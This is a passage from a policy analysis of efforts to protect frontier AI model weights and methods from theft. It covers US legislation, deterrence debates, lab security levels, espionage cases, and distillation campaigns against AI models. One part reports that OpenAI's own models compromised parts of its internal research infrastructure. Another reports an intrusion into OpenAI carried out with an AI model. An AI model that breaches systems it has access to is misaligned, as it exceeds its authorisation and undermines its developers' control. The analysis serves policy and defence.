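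In June 2025 four members of the House introduced a bill, U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), that would require the NSA to study the problem and write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending advanced AI from theft by foreign governments and other well-funded attackers. According to Rep. Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), the sponsors were Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer, the senior Republican and Democrat on the subcommittee that oversees the NSA, and John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led the House committee on China.

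The bill covers theft of weights, architectures and "core algorithmic insights", whether by insiders, by hackers or through a model's public interface. It would clearly cover a method that a spy reads on a staff forum, which Grassley's whistleblower bill might not.

The bill would require the NSA to identify weaknesses in data centres and at AI companies, work out which information would most help a thief, and suggest defences. Its analysts would interview experts, study the companies' safety policies and visit their sites. The agency would also have to work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to secure AI models against states, a description that fits RAND. It would give the two intelligence committees a progress report after 90 days and a final report, including a public version, after 270 days.

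Two of the bill's requirements come close to Aschenbrenner's proposals. The NSA would have to say which levels of security, if any, would need substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing AI. It would also have to describe a hypothetical project to build AI in a "highly secure governmental environment", with vetted staff, security clearances and protection against spies.

The sponsors may have taken this from the essay, but by then the Commission and Gladstone had also discussed a government project, and RAND had already concluded that companies would need official help to reach its top security level. The likely research partner suggests that RAND influenced the bill at least as much as Aschenbrenner did.

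The bill is sensible whether or not one wants a government project. Aschenbrenner relied on an unnamed expert for his claim that only such a project could keep the risk of theft low. The NSA, which has tried to break into well-guarded systems for decades, knows better than almost anyone whether that claim is right. The sponsors also specified that the question about government involvement does not authorise any regulation, so the study would not commit Congress to anything.

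Under the same clause, the bill would strengthen lab security only if the labs followed the NSA's advice. In *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"*, MacKenzie announced that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill as a way to strengthen that security.

### What Congress enacted

Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young introduced a companion bill in November 2025. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), replaces the playbook with "guidance" and leaves out the question about government involvement and the hypothetical project. It is otherwise more practical, and calls for procedures to protect model weights, ways to vet staff and controls on network access. It also covers sabotage as well as theft, doubles the time for the progress report to 180 days and allows a year for the final one. A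 summary on Sen. Kelly's website, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, presents the bill as a way to keep the country's lead in defence and technology.

The Senate bill had not become law by February 2026, but Congress had already enacted a shorter provision with a similar aim. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, requires the NSA to develop guidance to defend AI "from technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The section shares some phrasing with the House bill, including a passage about information that would "contribute to progress made by" a rival. Its drafters probably knew the House bill, though the section does not mention it.

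Section 6601 leaves out much of what the bills include. It does not mention model weights, insiders or algorithmic insights by name. The NSA may consult companies but does not have to. It must publish the voluntary guidance, but it has no deadline and may keep the guidance classified.

In March 2026 the NSA published guidance on AI supply chain risks, such as poisoned training data and attacks that extract data from a model, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The guidance overlaps with section 6601 but seems aimed at organisations that use AI as much as at labs whose models might be stolen. CADE does not describe it as the guidance that Congress ordered.

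The unit that would do this work also predates the warnings. Paul Nakasone, who later joined OpenAI's board, announced the NSA's AI Security Center in September 2023, while he was running the agency. By November 2026, the agency's page listed it as the Super Intelligence Security Center and used "SI" in place of "AI" throughout, including in a claim to "decades-long SI expertise". The center's stated purpose is to secure superintelligence in national-security systems and the defence industry. That covers a lab's military work more clearly than its unreleased research models.

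The defence act's firmest security clause applies through Pentagon contracts. In section 1513, Congress told the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it buys. The Pentagon must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits, according to the summary in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). It is then to add the framework to its procurement rules, so that companies developing, storing or hosting AI for the military have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*.

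This could affect the labs more than guidance would, because a company that wants the contract has to meet its terms. It is unclear how much of a lab it would cover. If the framework applies only to the model the Pentagon buys, a company could guard that copy well and leave its next model open to hundreds of engineers. Section 1512, by contrast, concerns the Pentagon's own systems. It requires a policy against dangers such as tampered training data and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

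### The proposals of 2026

The Senate Intelligence Committee went further in May 2026. Section 701 of its annual bill for the intelligence agencies, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would set up a three-year pilot programme for the NSA to give AI developers secret intelligence about foreign attempts to exploit their systems. This intelligence could help a lab much more than general advice, because a security team that knows which software a foreign agency has broken into can look for the intruder.

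The programme would also cover attempts to extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival questions the model and trains its own on the answers. Only developers that already serve the Pentagon or an intelligence agency could take part. The bill also limits the programme to "a United States citizen", wording that doesn't fit companies and that the drafters will presumably correct. The programme would tell labs who was attacking them, but the bill expressly forbids the NSA to use it to set standards, requirements or even best practices for AI development.

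In August, the Senate Intelligence Committee published its explanation of the bill, *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee wrote that members had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in how the government engages AI companies on foreign espionage. It directed the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to brief AI companies and researchers, and supported faster security clearances for them. The report doesn't name the people who told members about the gap. They may have included Aschenbrenner, Gladstone, RAND or the labs.

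The same bill would make it easier to prosecute people who steal algorithmic secrets. Section 810 would treat any enterprise based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as an instrument of a foreign government under the economic espionage law. Prosecutors currently have to prove that link. If an engineer takes a training method from an American lab to a private start-up in Beijing, they may have to charge him with ordinary trade-secret theft because they can't show that the start-up acts for the state. Under the bill, they could establish the link by showing that the start-up is based in China. Section 811 would also make it a crime to send trade secrets out of the country without authorisation.

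Tougher penalties mainly deter people who expect to be caught and plan to stay within reach of American courts. An engineer who leaves the country for good is harder to deter, and the law does nothing about hackers working abroad.

Congress often passes the intelligence bill as part of the defence act, as it did in 2025. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence act, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

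The toughest federal proposal on theft, the FRONTIER Act, came from outside the intelligence committees. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, lists unauthorised access to model weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident in its own right. Companies would report such incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

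This would close the largest gap in California's SB 53, under which a lab has to report a theft only if someone dies or is hurt. It would also apply to staff who access model weights without permission, which Saunders said OpenAI could not prevent. A flaw that nobody had used would still not count as an incident. However, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the companies' safety frameworks, and could use them to require decent access controls. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and the record in U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September.

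| Measure | What it would do about theft | Would labs have to comply? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | NSA playbook (House) or guidance (Senate) | No | Introduced in 2025; Senate version not passed by February 2026 |
| Defence act for 2026, section 6601 | NSA guidance, no deadline | No | Law since December 2025 |
| Defence act for 2026, section 1513 | Security framework for AI the Pentagon buys | Yes, as a condition of contracts | Law since December 2025 |
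| Intelligence bill for 2027 | Shared intelligence; wider espionage offences | No duty to secure models | Approved by committee in May 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports of theft; minimum requirements for frameworks | Yes | In House committees |

On 2 June 2026, Trump also acted on his own authority by signing Executive Order 14409, which treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to devise secret tests of how well models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable ones, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The tests measure the damage a model could do, not how well its developer guards it, though the results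 could show which models most need guarding.

In October 2026 the administration had still not published its framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, pointed out that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. So they could not tell whether the government was asking labs to protect their weights.

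### Whether a secret project would provoke rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, makes the best-known case against a government project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. All three take superintelligence as seriously as Aschenbrenner does.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the position of the country that is behind. If its rival gets superintelligence first, the rival may dominate it permanently, or may lose control of the system, in which case everyone may die. Either danger gives the government a strong reason to stop the rival's project, and it has many ways to do so, from hacking a training run to bombing a data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,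 and think it already describes the position of the United States and China.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumes rivals would accept permanent defeat or the risk of extinction without trying to prevent it. The purpose of a huge, heavily guarded site would also be obvious. Katzke and Futerman had made a similar point about attacks on data centres a few months earlier, but they saw the danger as a reason for both countries to agree to hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep the threat of sabotage and make it more predictable, for instance by building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance how each side would respond.

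If peace depends on each country being able to see and disrupt the other's project, a lab that no foreign agency could enter would make the balance less stable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want companies to protect weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their reasoning supports strong security against criminals, but gives less support to shutting out the Chinese state completely.

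The Harrises describe almost the same behaviour by China as *Superintelligence Strategy* does but reach the opposite conclusion. Intelligence professionals told them there was a real possibility that China would wait until an American lab was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, sabotage the lab so that it could not finish, and give the stolen work to a Chinese company. Because the theft comes first in this scenario, sabotage helps China win, whereas in *Superintelligence Strategy* it restrains both countries. The Harrises want an American project to be able to disrupt foreign ones from the start, and they think the race has already begun.

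Their scenario exposes a weakness in MAIM. A country that can steal a rival's model has less reason to destroy it, so poor security undermines the deterrent too. Preventing theft and preventing sabotage are partly separate problems, since a data centre can protect its weights from theft and still be an easy target for a missile. The United States could therefore make its labs much more secure against theft while leaving rivals able to sabotage them. It could also let foreign inspectors see how much computing a project was using without showing them the weights.

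Sabotage would also be hard to time. A government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival was about to succeed, and the most important progress might be in software, which satellites can't detect. It might strike too late, or start a war over a training run that would have failed anyway. These difficulties weaken the claim that the standoff would be stable, but they don't make a government project any safer, because a rival that is unsure how close the project is to succeeding may be more inclined to attack it.

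### Openness and the fear of state control

Others accepted Aschenbrenner's description of the labs but drew the opposite lesson. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a letter defending the company's release of model weights. He wrote that America's adversaries were very good at espionage, that a thief could carry a model on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies were far from able to stop such theft. He argued that closing models would therefore keep them from start-ups and universities but not from the Chinese government.

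Meta had a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is reasonable for models that do little harm in anyone's hands, as Aschenbrenner said of GPT-4. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency reached a compatible conclusion the same month, advising the government to watch for dangers from open-weight models but not to restrict them yet.

Even if spy agencies can steal a dangerous model's weights, a company still has reason not to publish them. A spy agency usually keeps stolen weights to itself, while publication also makes them available to terrorist groups and criminal gangs. Publishing one model also doesn't commit a company to publishing the next, which it may want to test before deciding. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece for national-security readers, distinguished between released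 and unreleased models and argued that the real risk to the United States was the theft of unreleased ones. It cited estimates that China was only seven to ten months behind.

Critics of a state project also fear what the American government might do with superintelligence, and the Harrises share this fear. They write that existing checks and balances were not designed for so much concentrated power, and propose controls modelled on the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no one person or small group could use the system alone. They also want a way to pass the economic benefits on to ordinary Americans. It is unclear whether a president would accept such limits on a secret programme. The nuclear comparison is not very reassuring, since an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

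Congress has so far kept almost everything voluntary, which protects companies from state control but also lets a lab accept the NSA's briefings and change nothing. If the former OpenAI researcher was right that companies expect little punishment for bad security, guidance will not persuade them to slow their research. A reporting duty and a minimum standard, like those in the FRONTIER Act, would put some pressure on them without requiring the government to run a lab.

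## What later events show about the warnings

Congress left most security decisions to the companies, so what the companies have done since 2024 is some of the best evidence about whether Aschenbrenner and Saunders were right. The record of known thefts and the progress of Chinese AI are harder to interpret.

### What OpenAI changed

In June 2024, the month Aschenbrenner published his essay, OpenAI posted a description of how it protected its research systems. More than one person had to approve access to the storage holding research models' weights, and the network blocked outgoing traffic except to approved addresses. Paul Nakasone, the former head of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board the same month.

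These are sensible defences against the kind of theft Saunders described. But he complained that staff could get round OpenAI's controls, and a list of controls can't show whether he was right.

OpenAI tightened its security further over the following year. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had adopted "information tenting", under which staff could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues cleared to know about it. It had also moved some of its technology to offline computers, put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms and blocked internet connections by default. According to the newspaper, OpenAI sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

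This is close to the first improvements Aschenbrenner wanted, which would limit knowledge of a breakthrough's details to a small, vetted group. It doesn't show that his memo or essay persuaded anyone, since DeepSeek had given OpenAI a commercial reason to act. But OpenAI probably wouldn't have accepted this much inconvenience if it had thought its old arrangements were good enough.

Some gaps remained in 2026. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. According to the *Tom's Hardware* report that Harjas cites, the intruders used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and reached OpenAI's internal codebase, where they proposed a harmless change as proof. Nobody has said they reached any weights. But a codebase can contain many of the methods Aschenbrenner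 wanted to protect, and an intelligence service has far more resources than a start-up.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, acknowledged that the company's models had also "compromised parts of our internal research infrastructure". It listed weak access controls among the problems that the whole computer industry had neglected for decades, and asked governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. In 2024, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the California bill that would have imposed such a requirement.

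### Which security level the labs have reached

No leading lab publishes a full assessment of itself on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to rely on people who know the companies. Their estimates have changed surprisingly little:

- **February 2024.** Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. He gave the estimate in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.
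- **May 2025.** Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind, said Thiergart (2025), in *Security*.
- **December 2026.** Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

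The newspaper also cited security reviews that found both companies highly vulnerable to state hackers. Accounts of its report differ slightly on the companies' security level. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) also puts them "at or just below" level three, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. The difference matters for Saunders's complaint because RAND's security levels include protection against insiders starting at level three (SL3).

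Ladish and Thiergart were giving informed guesses, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. The levels are broad enough that a lab could improve considerably without reaching the next one. Still, none of the three estimates puts a typical leading lab near SL5, the level Aschenbrenner thought AGI would need. Ladish's estimate does suggest that Aschenbrenner was too pessimistic about ordinary attackers when he put the labs at the bottom of the scale.

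A lab may also have to improve its security just to stay at the same level, because AI is making attacks cheaper. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a controlled test by Epoch AI. The model worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users. RAND gives $1,000 as the upper limit for an SL1 amateur.

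In their own safety frameworks, the labs also promise less than SL5. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended roughly SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it, the kind of model whose theft Aschenbrenner feared most. OpenAI's April 2025 framework promised security controls for its more dangerous models but described them in general terms, without a RAND level. That July, ChatGPT agent became the first product OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology, and the company said it had activated the matching safeguards.

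Anthropic made a more specific claim in May 2025, when it announced that it had put its ASL-3 protections in place for a new model. These included more than 100 security controls, among them limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. But days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against employees with lasting access to systems that process weights. A lab could therefore meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of RAND's SL3. The narrower standard would still require protection against the people Saunders described, who were able to reach GPT-4 without permission.

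Ladish thought commercial incentives might push companies to SL3 or even SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed SL5 would cost about a third of a company's budget, which creates the tragedy of the commons that Aschenbrenner described. The later estimates fit his expectation well.

Thiergart also wanted SL5, but doubted that the labs could reach it by copying the government. She argued that official clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its best researchers are not American citizens, and that the strict separation of teams usual in secret programmes would reduce productivity too much. Her objections apply to much of Aschenbrenner's later list. She wanted new ways of vetting foreign researchers so that the United States could keep them.

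### Linwei Ding and the thefts that became public

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who copied files through Apple Notes, was Aschenbrenner's best documented example of weak security. Ding joined Google in 2019 and uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan, which proposed in its documents to replicate and improve on Google's computing platform.

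In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* said he had stolen trade secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

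The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Each of the remaining counts carried up to ten years. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

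In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). They included his own company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and he is appealing his conviction.

The case supports Aschenbrenner's description of the labs better than his description of China. If a feeble, disorganised thief could copy files for a year from the company Aschenbrenner thought had the best security, a trained spy could probably have done much more. But Ding seems to have wanted to get rich from a start-up. The acquittal makes the case a poor example of state espionage, although it doesn't prove that Beijing had no part in the theft, since prosecutors had to meet a high standard of proof.

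American labs have also accused each other. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to obtain source code and other secrets. OpenAI denied this. The following February, a judge dismissed the complaint because it described what former xAI employees had done but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to amend it. Even with full powers to sue, a company can struggle to show that a rival used what a new employee knew, and it would be much harder to show this about a lab in Beijing.

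No confirmed theft of model weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind appears to be public. Gladstone's sources said such thefts were happening regularly, but gave no example that outsiders can check.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. According to Ladish, most attacks by states go undetected by their victims. He based this on leaked NSA records, which list as targets many organisations that have never publicly reported a break-in. Companies can also keep quiet about attacks they detect, as OpenAI did in 2023.

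Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. If the public would learn of such a theft 20 percent of the time, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 44 percent. If the public would learn of it 90 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 9 percent. The history of undisclosed breaches makes the 20 percent figure more realistic.

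### How far behind Chinese models are

The period covered by Aschenbrenner's prediction about leaked breakthroughs ended in June 2026. The most useful public evidence for judging it is how closely Chinese models follow American ones. The best Chinese models are usually open-weight, so anyone can test them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open-weight model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. On 3 December, it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind.

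Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

Chinese models trail by more in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October, GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 to be well behind the strongest closed American models.

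All these figures compare public models. American labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka points out, so their real lead could be longer. A Chinese lab might also have a better model that it hasn't released.

The gap has been small for a long time. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that alarmed American companies in January 2025, was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. Aschenbrenner had expected secrecy to put American labs years ahead. They did not get that far ahead, so either the discoveries leaked or secrecy helped less than he thought.

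### What else could explain a small gap

Chinese labs kept up despite having fewer chips. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad.

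Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show how large a gap in computing the Chinese labs had to make up by other means. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch's index using about 6.6 × 10^25 training operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 using about 5.8 × 10^24, one-eleventh as many. If better methods reduce the computing needed by a factor of almost three each year, as in the estimate RAND cites, ordinary progress over that time would account for a factor of about 1.7 and leave a factor of nearly seven unexplained.

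Some of the difference may be error, since Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative and a company can tune a model to do well on tests. The rest could come from unusually good Chinese research, leaked American methods, or training on American models' answers, but the calculation can't distinguish among them.

### Independent research and hiring

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the best test so far of whether independent research can reproduce a lab's unpublished methods. Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as one of the likely ways to overcome the shortage of training data. OpenAI used it to train its first reasoning model, o1, which it announced in September 2024 without publishing the training method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

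DeepSeek explained that it had trained R1 by giving the model problems with answers a computer could check, having it attempt each one many times, and adjusting its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. DeepSeek had published the training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

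Chen had good reason to complain if he thought DeepSeek had stolen the method, so his statement is strong evidence that at least one key idea reached China without a spy. It also supports Patel's objection about simultaneous invention. OpenAI had helped a little by announcing o1, because researchers who know something works can search for it with much more confidence.

R1 came out before the period Aschenbrenner's prediction covered, so it can't show whether any later method leaked. But it weakens his claim that a country without American methods would be stuck at the data wall.

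Chinese companies can also hire people who have worked at American labs. Tencent, for example, made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist in December 2025. An experienced researcher can help a company without taking any documents, because they know which approaches failed and can save colleagues months of work. Much of what such people bring is ordinary skill that they are free to use.

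### Distillation

American labs and officials have complained most about distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model, including any reasoning shown with them. The resulting model is an imperfect copy, but the company avoids much of the research needed to train a good one.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

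DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to transfer R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. By that standard, Moonshot and MiniMax had enough exchanges to teach a model a good deal, although the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how useful each one was. Anthropic also acknowledged that distillation is common and legitimate when a company uses it on its own models.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, backed the complaint, saying that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that six companies had run large campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok.

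DeepSeek has denied part of this. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company said it had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's answers. It said the underlying model was trained on ordinary web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, because such text was common online by 2024, and it would explain why a Chinese model might sometimes sound like ChatGPT. But DeepSeek's denial covers only R1 and its underlying model, so it does not address Anthropic's later accusation.

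Distillation doesn't fit either man's warning very well. Someone distilling a model doesn't need access to its weights, so neither the access controls Saunders complained about nor sealed rooms and vetted staff would prevent it. Isolating finished models, as Aschenbrenner proposed, would prevent it only by taking them off the market. For models already on sale, labs have to rely on spotting suspicious accounts and hiding the models' reasoning.

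### What would distinguish theft from the alternatives

The timing of Chinese releases is some evidence against regular use of stolen secrets. A company can usually distil a model only after its release, while a thief can take weights or methods that are still secret. If Chinese labs regularly relied on theft, they should sometimes release a new ability before the American lab that discovered it, or at almost the same time. Instead, the best open-weight models have usually followed public American ones by two to six months. This delay fits distillation and independent work better, though a careful thief might also wait.

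The larger gap in cybersecurity also fits distillation better than stolen weights. Stolen weights would give a company all of a model's abilities, including hacking, while distillation captures only what appears in the model's outputs, and American labs try to stop their models from helping with attacks. This is weak evidence at best, because Chinese developers may also have put less effort into hacking.

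Better evidence would depend on what the thief took:

- **Weights.** A lab can compare an open-weight model directly with its own. Two models trained separately should have very different weights, while a modified copy usually keeps recognisable patterns. In July 2025, an anonymous group used such a comparison to allege that Huawei had built a model from one of Alibaba's, which Huawei denied. The test works only if the suspect publishes the weights, which a government with a stolen model would be unlikely to do.
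- **Methods.** Matching ideas prove little, but matching accidents would be hard to explain away, such as the same odd setting or the same mistake in the code. A lab could plant harmless errors in its internal documents and watch for them elsewhere. Records of failed experiments would support a Chinese lab's claim to have found a method itself.
- **Distillation.** The American company has the account records, and could let an independent auditor examine them.

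Intelligence agencies may already have evidence of another kind, from intercepted messages or informants. If so, they have not published it.

### How each warning has held up

| Warning | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's engineers could get round its controls and take GPT-4 (Saunders) | Supported, except for the number | Sworn testimony that OpenAI has not contradicted; only its access records could confirm "hundreds" |
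| OpenAI put speed ahead of security (both men) | Supported for 2023 and early 2024 | Several former insiders agreed, and OpenAI later tightened its controls considerably |
| The labs could not keep out a capable state (Aschenbrenner) | Supported | Every estimate from 2024 to 2026 puts the typical leading lab below the level needed |
| Key breakthroughs would leak to China by June 2026 (Aschenbrenner) | Untestable on public evidence | The small gap has several other explanations |
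| China could not get past the data wall without American methods (Aschenbrenner) | Unsupported | DeepSeek appears to have found a central method itself |
| China would make stealing AGI a top national priority (Aschenbrenner) | Unsupported so far | The best documented thief worked for himself; the distillation campaigns came from companies |

The last judgement could change quickly, because Aschenbrenner expected the all-out effort only once China's leaders understood what AGI meant. The deadline for his prediction that key breakthroughs would leak has passed, and nobody has publicly identified one that China obtained by spying. A broader prediction, that some valuable know-how would be stolen, may well have come true. Hacktron reached OpenAI's code in July 2026, just after the deadline, and it would be surprising if no foreign service had managed something similar in the year before.
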